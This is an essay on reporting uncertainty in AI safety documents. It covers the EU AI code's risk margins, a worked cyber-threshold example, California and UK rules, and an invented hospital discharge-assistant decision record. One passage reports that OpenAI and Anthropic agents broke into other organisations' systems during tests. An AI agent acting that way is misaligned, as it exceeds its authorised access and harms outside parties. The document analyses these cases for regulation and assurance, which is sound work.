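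The code is one voluntary way to comply with the Act, which is binding. According to the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the signatories include Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI, while xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that Meta declined. Companies that don't sign have to demonstrate compliance another way. Signatories can expect less scrutiny and smaller fines, but the code states that following it is not "conclusive evidence of compliance".

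Enforcement began on 2 August 2026. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, can now demand documents, test models and request access to them. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) gives the maximum fine as 3% of global turnover or €15 million. The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler). In September, a Commission spokesman said that it could also "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models", according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026).

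The first hard case concerns the OpenAI and Anthropic agents that broke into other organisations' systems during tests. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that the EU is investigating both companies. Constantin (2026) writes in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests. Lawyers argue that the Act exempts research and so does not cover testing at all.

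If the lawyers are right, signatories have promised more than the law requires, because Measure 4.2 covers decisions to continue developing or using a model as well as decisions to release it. But the Model Report is due only when the model goes on the market. A company could use a powerful model internally, as Anthropic was doing with Model 2 in August, before it had to send the AI Office a report.

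### What the developer must write

The developer first writes a general framework, which it must finalise at least two weeks before release. The framework contains the developer's acceptance criteria and the safeguards it will need at each capability level, or "tier". The developer then applies the framework to a particular model.

| Measure | What the developer must work out or explain | Key wording |
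|---|---|---|
| 3.4 | How probable and how severe the harm is, for each risk | "quantitative, semi-quantitative, and/or qualitative" |
| 4.1 | Tiers or other criteria for deciding whether a risk is acceptable | "measurable" |
| 4.1 | A safety margin | "limitations, changes, and uncertainties" |
| 7.2, point 1 | Why the risk is acceptable, with details of the margin | "a detailed justification" |
| 7.2, point 2 | When that justification would fail | "reasonably foreseeable conditions" |
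| 7.2, point 3 | How the company decided, and whether outsiders influenced it | "input from external actors" |

The code deals with uncertainty most directly through the safety margin, which has to allow for three kinds of error. The danger may grow after the assessment, for example because the model improves. The assessment may be too optimistic, perhaps because testers failed to bring out the model's full ability. The safeguards may fail if somebody gets around them or switches them off. A developer that allows fully for these errors will end up close to the "cannot rule out" rule, since a wide margin means treating doubtful models as dangerous.

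Measure 4.1 also mentions the "historical accuracy of similar assessments", which is a good idea because a company can check it. If its last three models all turned out to be more capable than it had reported, it should use a wider margin for the next one.

Measure 3.4 is weaker. A developer may give a full probability distribution, but one of the code's examples of an estimate is the word "moderate", which is as hard to interpret as Anthropic's "low". The measure also doesn't require developers to state how confident they are in their estimates.

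Outside evaluators must normally test the model too. Under Appendix 3.5, a developer that searches early and still can't find qualified evaluators must count the missing check as additional uncertainty. Developers can also skip the outside tests if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than one they have already assessed. Among other conditions, the new model must score no higher on quick benchmarks, which is weak evidence if both models get nearly everything right, and the developer must know of no other difference that would materially increase the risk.

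Under Measure 7.3, the Model Report must contain the test results, an account of how testers brought out the model's abilities, and at least five random samples from each relevant test. If 10% of a test's transcripts contained a problem, five random samples would miss it 59% of the time (0.9^5). Officials would need 29 samples for a 95% chance of seeing the problem. They can ask for more, but they first need a reason to suspect that something is wrong.

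### A model just below the threshold

Suppose that, under a developer's framework, a model reaches the cyber tier if it completes at least 60% of attack exercises on its own. At that tier, the developer must vet users and monitor for attacks. A new model completes 114 of 200 exercises, or 57%.

If the exercises are a fair sample of such tasks, the 95% interval from sampling error alone is about 50% to 64%. Suppose also that outside testers raised the previous model's score 5 points by giving it better tools, and that the developer expects updates to add 4 points over the next six months. Adding both to the new model's score gives 66%, well above the threshold.

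The developer can calculate a suitable margin by adding 5 points for weak testing, 4 for updates and about 6 for chance (1.645 standard errors of 3.5 points each, for one-sided 95% confidence). The total is 15 points, so the model would be safely below the tier only if it scored 45% or lower. Even this margin may be too small, because the first two figures are rough guesses.

The code requires an "appropriate" margin but doesn't prescribe this calculation, so a developer in a hurry might decide that 2 points are enough. The table compares invented extracts from two reports on the same model.

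| Measure | A report that hides the doubt | A report that exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| 3.4 | "Cyber risk is moderate." | "We put the chance of an attack costing over €100 million at 1–10% a year, by expert judgement. Our confidence is low." |
| 4.1 | "With a safety margin of 2 points, the score of 57% remains below the threshold of 60%." | "Our margin is 15 points. At 57%, we cannot rule out that the model has reached the tier." |
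| 7.2, point 1 | "The model has not reached the tier, so the risk is acceptable." | "We are releasing it with the tier's safeguards. Our main doubt is whether monitors would notice an attack divided among many accounts." |
| 7.2, point 2 | "A material increase in capability would require a new assessment." | "Our reasons fail if monitors miss more than 1 in 20 planted attacks, or if anyone gets the model to score 75%." |
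| 7.2, point 3 | "Independent evaluators took part, and we considered their findings." | "Outside testers had 10 working days and asked for 20. They advised a delay. We declined because the stricter safeguards were ready." |

Every sentence in the first report could be true, and the report includes something under every heading. An official could object that the justification isn't "detailed" or that the margin isn't "appropriate", but both words are open to argument. The official could also find the number of exercises among the test results and calculate the interval, but that depends on somebody doing the arithmetic, much as the Nimrod signatories depended on somebody reading the hazard list.

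The two reports also lead to different decisions. The second developer vets its users and pays for monitoring, while the first releases the same model without either. The second report also makes its developer look more dangerous. Unless the AI Office challenges reports like the first, developers will learn that being candid puts them at a disadvantage.

### Updates and readers

Measure 7.6 requires an update when a developer has reason to believe that its justification has been "materially undermined". Examples include a listed condition coming true, new tools for the model, a change in how people use it, and a serious incident or near miss. Under a rule like this, the duct rupture on another Nimrod in 2004 would have been a reason to reopen the safety case.

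If the developer deliberately changes the model, it must update its report before releasing the change. For other updates, it has "a reasonable amount of time", which could mean a week or three months. Reports on a company's most capable models also need updating at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when a stronger model will replace the current one within a month.

The AI Office receives the Model Report by the day of release, redacted only where national security laws require it. A developer acting in good faith may deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if it immediately supplies an interim version with its reasons for proceeding. Officials may therefore read the developer's reasons three weeks before they see most of the evidence, while people are already using the model.

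The public gets much less information. Measure 10.2 requires developers to publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they may remove commercial secrets and details that would weaken their safeguards. The summary must describe the results and safeguards at a high level, but it can omit the safety margin and the conditions under which the justification fails.

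Developers should publish those conditions where they safely can. In the example, a security researcher who got the model to score 75% would have invalidated the developer's justification, but would not know that if only the company and the AI Office had read the report.

### California and Britain

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, relies more on public documents. Large developers must publish a safety framework. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments and of outside evaluators' involvement. They may redact trade secrets and security details, but must describe and justify the redactions as far as they can. They also send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risk from using models internally. These summaries partly cover the period before a European Model Report is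 due.

SB 53 does not require a safety margin or the conditions under which a developer's reasoning would fail. It forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they are reasonable and made in good faith. It is unclear whether a true but selective sentence, such as the first report's remark about the 57% score, would count as misleading. A company can write one framework with both laws in mind. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) draws mainly on the EU chapter and secondarily on SB 53 and existing company policies.

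Britain has no equivalent law. According to the House of Commons Library briefing *AI safety* (Rough, 2026), the government promised in 2024 to introduce binding rules for the most powerful models but has not done so. It relies instead on non-legislative measures such as AISI's testing. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026) identified ten gaps to fill, including "pre-release safety evidence".

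That evidence would be more useful if Britain also filled other gaps on the committee's list, including the lack of definitions of harms and acceptable risks, independent verification of safety claims, and a power to stop. If Britain required only the evidence, officials would have no agreed limit to compare it with and no power to act on it. The committee's inclusion of acceptable risk is especially welcome because the EU code leaves that judgement to the developer.

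### Self-set criteria, secrecy and a small regulator

The most obvious objection to the EU code is that developers choose the tier, the test, the margin and the verdict themselves. But a company must finalise its criteria at least two weeks before release. It can still revise its framework, but it must give the AI Office the new version and explain what changed and why. These rules are a good defence against a company raising its risk threshold from 60% to 65% in the final week, but they do little about a threshold that was too high from the start. To address that, the AI Office would have to compare companies' frameworks and challenge the outliers, which it is well placed to do because it receives every signatory's framework.

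Confidential reports let a developer tell a regulator about a weakness in its monitors without telling attackers. The AI Office should also see the kind of evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's published assessment. But critics can say that confidentiality also protects companies from embarrassment, and outsiders cannot tell whether officials have asked hard questions about the evidence. The AI Office could publish how many reports it has sent back and the most common reasons, without revealing any company's secrets.

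The shortage of staff is harder to answer. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the evaluation unit has 36 people, and Pisonero Hernández, writing for Agence Europe, counts 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff as working on AI safety. The code's drafters wanted 100 in the safety unit alone, according to their statement in *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Future of Life Institute's online edition of the text. They assumed that the rules would apply to only 5–15 developers, so a unit of 36 would have between two and seven officials for each. But they also warned that hundreds of models could soon exceed the Act's computing threshold. Investigations can also be slow, as METR took eleven weeks to investigate the pace of research at a single company.

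The office can appoint independent experts to evaluate models, under rules described in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The European Commission also convened its scientific panel on 9 October to discuss loss-of-control incidents. Whistleblowers and companies that build on the models can report problems directly. These channels help officials decide where to look, but someone still has to read the reports closely enough to ask why a margin is 2 points instead of 15.

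## A decision record, worked field by field

The more candid of the two invented EU reports would let an official see what the developer doubted and what would overturn its decision. A decision record gives the same information for any deployment, along with what someone approved and on what evidence. The example here is a hospital AI assistant that drafts discharge summaries, the letters that tell a patient's family doctor what happened in hospital and what to do next. A doctor must approve each draft before it goes out.

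Hospitals are already trying such tools. Nation.Cymru's *AI cuts time spent writing clinic letters by 70%* (2026) describes a small Welsh trial in which critical care clinicians spent 54% less time writing discharge letters. In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, eight clinicians at a Dutch hospital scored 292 pairs of summaries without knowing which ones a doctor had written. They rated the AI versions about as correct as the doctors' and more concise, but less complete. Reviewers rejected 3.1% of the AI versions.

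The record below is an invented example. The hospital, the assistant and all the numbers are fictional.

| Field | Entry | Error it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Decision sought | Let doctors use the assistant for 26 weeks. The alternatives are a larger test first, or no assistant. | The board approves "the AI project" without knowing what it has allowed. |
| Version and operating limits | Version 3.2 with its current settings; adults only; stays of up to 14 days; up to 1,000 drafts a week. | Staff use the assistant for children, or use a model that nobody tested. |
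| Top-level claim | At most 1 in 100 letters sent will lack something whose absence could harm the patient. | Each reader has a different idea of "safe". |
| Evidence | E1: 2 harmful omissions in 400 drafts (0.5%; 95% interval 0.06–1.8%). E2: doctors caught 30 of 50 planted omissions (60%; 45–74%). | Readers mistake a small test for a large one. |
| Assumptions | Doctors will check drafts as carefully in June as they did in the test. | Conditions change, and nobody realises that the claim depended on them. |
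| Open doubts | Eleven, each with an owner and a deadline. Three could change the decision. | Everyone assumes that somebody else is dealing with the problem. |
| Dissent | The chief pharmacist wanted a pharmacist to check every letter. The board chose a weekly sample because of the cost. | The board mistakes silence for agreement. |
| Likelihood and confidence | Likelihood: about 2 letters a week with a harmful omission, possibly up to 10. Confidence: medium, because the tests covered one hospital. | A low estimate hides weak evidence. |
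| Conditions of approval | A pharmacist checks 100 drafts a week, starting on the first day. | The hospital relies on a safeguard that never starts. |
| Events that reopen the decision | A new version; 6 harmful omissions in 400 sampled drafts; any patient harm that staff link to a draft. | Bad news arrives, but nobody has to act on it. |
| Expiry date | 9 July 2027. Drafting stops unless the board renews the approval. | A trial becomes permanent because nobody ends it. |
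| Signatory | The medical director, who accepts the remaining risk. | Nobody answers for the decision. |

The expiry date is necessary even though the record lists reopening events, because a reopening event works only if someone notices it.

Many of these fields come from published practice. The international standard for assurance cases, ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026-2 (*Systems and software engineering*, 2022), defines how claims, evidence and assumptions fit together, and allows claims that hold only until a stated date. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) lists 28 criteria for reporting tests of AI models. The criteria include stating which version was tested, how uncertain the scores are, what results would have changed the conclusion, and whether anyone disagreed with it. STREAM is for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, but these four items are just as useful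 in a hospital.

### What two omissions in 400 mean

A supplier might summarise the first test as "testing showed 99.5% accuracy". A hospital director could do little with that summary because it omits what counted as an error, how many drafts the supplier tested, and whether a doctor had already corrected them.

The definition of an error can greatly change the result. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Kornblith, 2025) reports that GPT-4 left out relevant information in 47% of summaries of 100 emergency visits, but only three of the errors in the study had the potential for permanent harm or worse. GPT-4 is long out of date, but the same problem would arise with a new model. The hospital therefore counts only omissions that could harm a patient, such as failing to mention that doctors stopped a blood thinner.

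The interval in the record comes from a standard exact method. If p is the true omission rate, the chance of two or fewer omissions in 400 drafts is

(1 − p)⁴⁰⁰ + 400 × p × (1 − p)³⁹⁹ + 79,800 × p² × (1 − p)³⁹⁸.

The upper end of the interval, about 1.8%, is the value of p at which this chance falls to 2.5%. The lower end, about 0.06%, is the value at which the chance of two *or more* omissions is 2.5%. At 1,000 summaries a week, the hospital should therefore expect about 5 harmful omissions a week before the doctor's check, though the average could plausibly be anywhere from under 1 to 18.

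In the second test, doctors caught 60% of the omissions that researchers had planted in drafts. If they do as well in practice, they will miss about 2 omissions a week. At the bad end of both tests' intervals, they would miss 55% of 18 omissions, or about 10 a week, which is just inside the board's limit of 1 in 100. Using the bad end of both intervals is cautious, but the calculation also assumes that real omissions are as easy to spot as planted ones. That may be false, so the record lists only medium confidence.

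The director could act on this version:

> "In 2 of 400 past cases, the draft had an omission that could have harmed the patient. At 1,000 drafts a week, we expect about 5 such omissions a week, although the average could be as high as 18. Doctors caught 60% of omissions in a separate test, so about 2 a week would reach family doctors, and possibly 10. We recommend approval if you fund a pharmacist to check 100 drafts a week."

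These four sentences take longer to read than one phrase, but the director can use them to decide what to pay for. They also suggest where to look for improvement. If training raised the doctors' catch rate from 60% to 80%, half as many omissions would get past them. Halving the assistant's rate of harmful omissions would have the same effect, but the hospital would need about 1,200 drafts without a harmful omission to show that the rate was below 0.25%.

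The full record has a longer entry for each piece of evidence. The ISO/IEC/IEEE standard gives every item four parts, which for the first test might look like this:

| Part | Entry for E1 |
|---|---|
| Artefact | The 400 drafts, the patients' records and the markers' notes |
| Scope | Adult patients discharged from this hospital last year; version 3.2 |
| Uncertainty | The interval of 0.06–1.8%; one draft per patient, although the assistant can write a different draft each time |
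| Assumptions | The two doctors who marked the drafts recognised every harmful omission |

The sample size is the easiest of these details to leave out and often the most important. *Real-World Implementation of Large Language Models for Writing Clinical Discharge Summaries* describes a system that researchers built with records from a group of London hospitals. They used 43 of their 52 cases for development and 9 for testing. By the zero-failure rule, even a perfect result on nine cases would be compatible with an error rate of up to 28%.

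### One doubt becomes a limit, a monitor and a trigger

Three of the eleven open doubts could change the decision.

| Doubt | Why it matters | Owner |
|---|---|---|
| D1: The assistant may lose medicine changes in long records. | One of the two omissions was among only 20 patients who had stayed more than 14 days. | Head of pharmacy |
| D2: The assistant may state something false. | The markers found no harmful false statements in 400 drafts, but that still allows 7 or 8 a week. | Clinical safety officer |
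| D3: Doctors may check less carefully once they trust the drafts. | If the drafts contain 18 harmful omissions a week, the claim holds only if doctors catch at least 8 of them. | Medical director |

D2 is a realistic worry. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, ten physicians gave 147 sets of comments on AI summaries and reported missing information more often than invented information. But one summary described a patient's "moderate" heart valve narrowing as "severe", which could have led to the wrong treatment.

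Bloomfield and Rushby want a conscious decision about every residual doubt, and D1 is an example. One omission among 20 long-stay patients is a rate of 5%, with an interval from about 0.1% to 25%. The test cannot show whether long stays are a serious problem or the one omission was bad luck. The hospital therefore excludes stays of more than 14 days, and doctors write those letters themselves.

Without the long stays, the test result would be 1 omission in 380 drafts, or 0.26%. The hospital should not report this lower figure, because it chose the limit after seeing that an omission came from a long stay. If that omission had come from the heart ward, the hospital might have excluded the heart ward and reported a similar improvement. The figure in the record stays at 0.5% until a new test gives a better one.

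The limit reduces the risk from D1 but doesn't remove it, since a patient can build up a long record in 12 days. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy (2023) offer a method for doubts like this in *Identifying Run-time Monitoring Requirements for Autonomous Systems*. Before deployment, engineers ask what could defeat each part of the safety case in operation. For each answer, they write down what to monitor, how to judge it, and what result will trigger a response.

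| Step | Entry for D1 |
|---|---|
| Operating limit | No drafts for stays of more than 14 days |
| Monitor | Each week, a pharmacist compares 100 drafts for stays of 8–14 days with the full patient records |
| Criterion | Harmful omissions in the latest 400 drafts, counted every four weeks |
| Trigger | 6 or more |
| Immediate response | Lower the limit to 7 days and reopen the decision |

The pharmacist looks at drafts before the doctor has corrected them, because omissions are more common at that stage and a rise will show up sooner.

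The trigger has to allow for chance variation. In Hawkins and Ryan Conmy's example, the operators of a driverless car respond when it misses 10% more pedestrians per 1,000 miles than it did in tests. If the hospital copied that margin, it would respond to any rate above 0.55%, which means 3 omissions in 400. An assistant whose true rate was still 0.5% would reach 3 about a third of the time, and staff would soon stop taking the alarm seriously. A trigger of 6 would produce false alarms in about 2% of the four-week periods. If the rate had risen to 2%, the pharmacist would reach that trigger 81% of the time. A smaller rise could go unnoticed for months, which is another reason for the expiry date.

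Reaching the trigger doesn't prove that the assistant is unsafe. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy allow the operator to rebut the new evidence, for instance by showing that it came from unusual conditions, as long as the rebuttal is recorded. Without a rebuttal, the operator must act, and any temporary restriction belongs at the top of the safety case, where everyone will see it.

### The supplier updates the model

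Seven weeks after approval, the supplier replaces version 3.2 with version 3.3. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy treat an unapproved version as a trigger even if nothing has gone wrong. The hospital's software checks the version number before each draft. It finds that 3.3 is not on the approved list and stops drafting, so doctors go back to writing the letters themselves.

A version number may not be enough. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) points out that an AI system can also change through new prompts, tools or workflows, sometimes faster than people can update the safety case by hand. The hospital's contract should therefore require notice of these changes too. Staff could also run the same 20 old records through the assistant every Monday and look for unexpected differences.

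The next step is to find which parts of the record the update affects. *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance* describes the "ripple effect" of a single change, which is hard to follow through poorly organised documents. In the hospital's record, every entry that depends on version 3.2 has a link to it. The first test is an obvious example. The second test also needs another look, because doctors may catch fewer omissions if the new drafts read more smoothly. The update doesn't affect the hospital's estimate of how many patients it discharges each week.

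Researchers have studied this problem as dynamic safety cases, which their owners revise while the system is in use. *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance* illustrates the idea with an aviation example, and *Dynamic Assurance Cases*, by Denney, Menzies and Pai, extends cases that engineers wrote at the design stage to cover later updates. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) suggests that after an update, software could rerun the checks that take little effort while people review the complex or high-impact claims. The hospital could automate its version check, but clinicians would still have to judge whether an omission is harmful.

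Lee and colleagues provide a template for the new claim, "AI system X remains acceptably safe after update U." The argument for it rests partly on the new version showing "no statistically significant degradation" compared with the old one. This condition is too weak for rare errors. Suppose the hospital tests version 3.3 on another 400 records and finds 9 harmful omissions. That is four and a half times as many as before, but the difference would not be significant in an ordinary two-sided test at the 5% level.

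A fixed pass mark is better. If the board accepted an upper limit of 1.8%, version 3.3 can have at most 2 omissions in 400 records. But about a third of updates as good as version 3.2 would fail this test by chance. With 1,200 records, the hospital could allow up to 12 omissions under the same limit, and an equally good update would pass 99% of the time. A version with twice the omission rate would also pass more than half the time, though its rate would still be within the range the board had accepted.

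Marking 1,200 drafts at ten minutes each takes 200 hours. No hospital could do that every month, so the hospital should insist that the supplier keep the old version available for several months after each update. If the new version passes, the board makes a new decision with its own signature and expiry date, and the old record stays on file.

### Which practices have evidence behind them

Most of these practices rest on expert judgement. Intervals have the firmest basis, because they follow from mathematics if the sample is fair. Experiments also show that people understand risk words better with numbers beside them, but better understanding doesn't guarantee a better decision.

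McCaslin and colleagues consulted 23 experts and had five people score two model reports to check that the criteria were clear. They describe STREAM as their "current best judgment" and stress that it covers only the quality of reporting, so a badly designed test can meet the standard if the developer describes it fully. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares three companies' reports with STREAM, but the reports all predate the standard, so the comparison cannot show whether STREAM improves reporting.

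The ISO/IEC/IEEE standard states the sensible principle that people can make better decisions when they understand the uncertainties. However, it sets no requirements for the quality of what goes into an assurance case, so a careless hospital could fill in every part with worthless evidence. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy illustrate their method with an example and leave evaluating its effectiveness to later work. There is also little experience to learn from, since Lee and colleagues found that at most 10% of the 112 studies they reviewed linked safety claims to monitoring and governance after deployment. Researchers have proposed tests of whether signatories understand a safety case, but have not yet tried them on real decision-makers.

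The best argument for the record is that its fields address failures that have already happened. The signatories of the Nimrod safety case did not know how many hazards were open, and Waymo lifted a freeway restriction a month before its cars drove into construction zones again. These failures justify using a record now, but they don't prove that one works. To help find out, researchers could give half of a group of hospital directors the phrase "99.5% accuracy" and the other half the four-sentence version, then ask how many hours of pharmacist time they would fund.

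### Keeping the doubts on the first page

Critics can object that a record like this will grow until nobody reads it. With eleven doubts, four-part evidence entries and a history of every version, the record could easily reach 60 pages, and readers would be almost as likely to miss a serious doubt on page 43 as one that nobody wrote down.

The answer is a one-page summary whose entries link to the full record. The international standard has a similar document, the assurance case report, which contains the claim and a complete index of the argument and evidence. The hospital's page might read:

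We approve version 3.2 for adults with stays of up to 14 days, until 9 July 2027. About 2 letters a week, and possibly 10, may lack something important; our confidence in this estimate is medium (see E1, E2). Three of the 11 doubts could change the decision: long records may cause more omissions, false statements may be more common than the test suggests, and doctors may stop checking carefully (see D1, D2, D3). The chief pharmacist dissented, wanting a check of every letter (see the pharmacist's note and the board's reply). We must stop and decide again if the version changes, a pharmacist finds 6 harmful omissions in 400 drafts, or staff link a draft to patient harm. The medical director accepted this decision.

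The phrase "3 of 11" matters because it shows the director that eight more doubts exist. Somebody should also assess those eight as a group. Without the links, the page would resemble the PowerPoint presentation at the Nimrod handover, which gave the signatories conclusions they had not checked.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) makes the related recommendation that an assurance case should expose the assumptions behind a safety claim instead of presenting safety as a yes-or-no property.

 

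Whoever writes the page still chooses which doubts go on it, and usually wants approval. The hospital could let the chief pharmacist, as the dissenter, add one doubt to the first page without the writer's consent.
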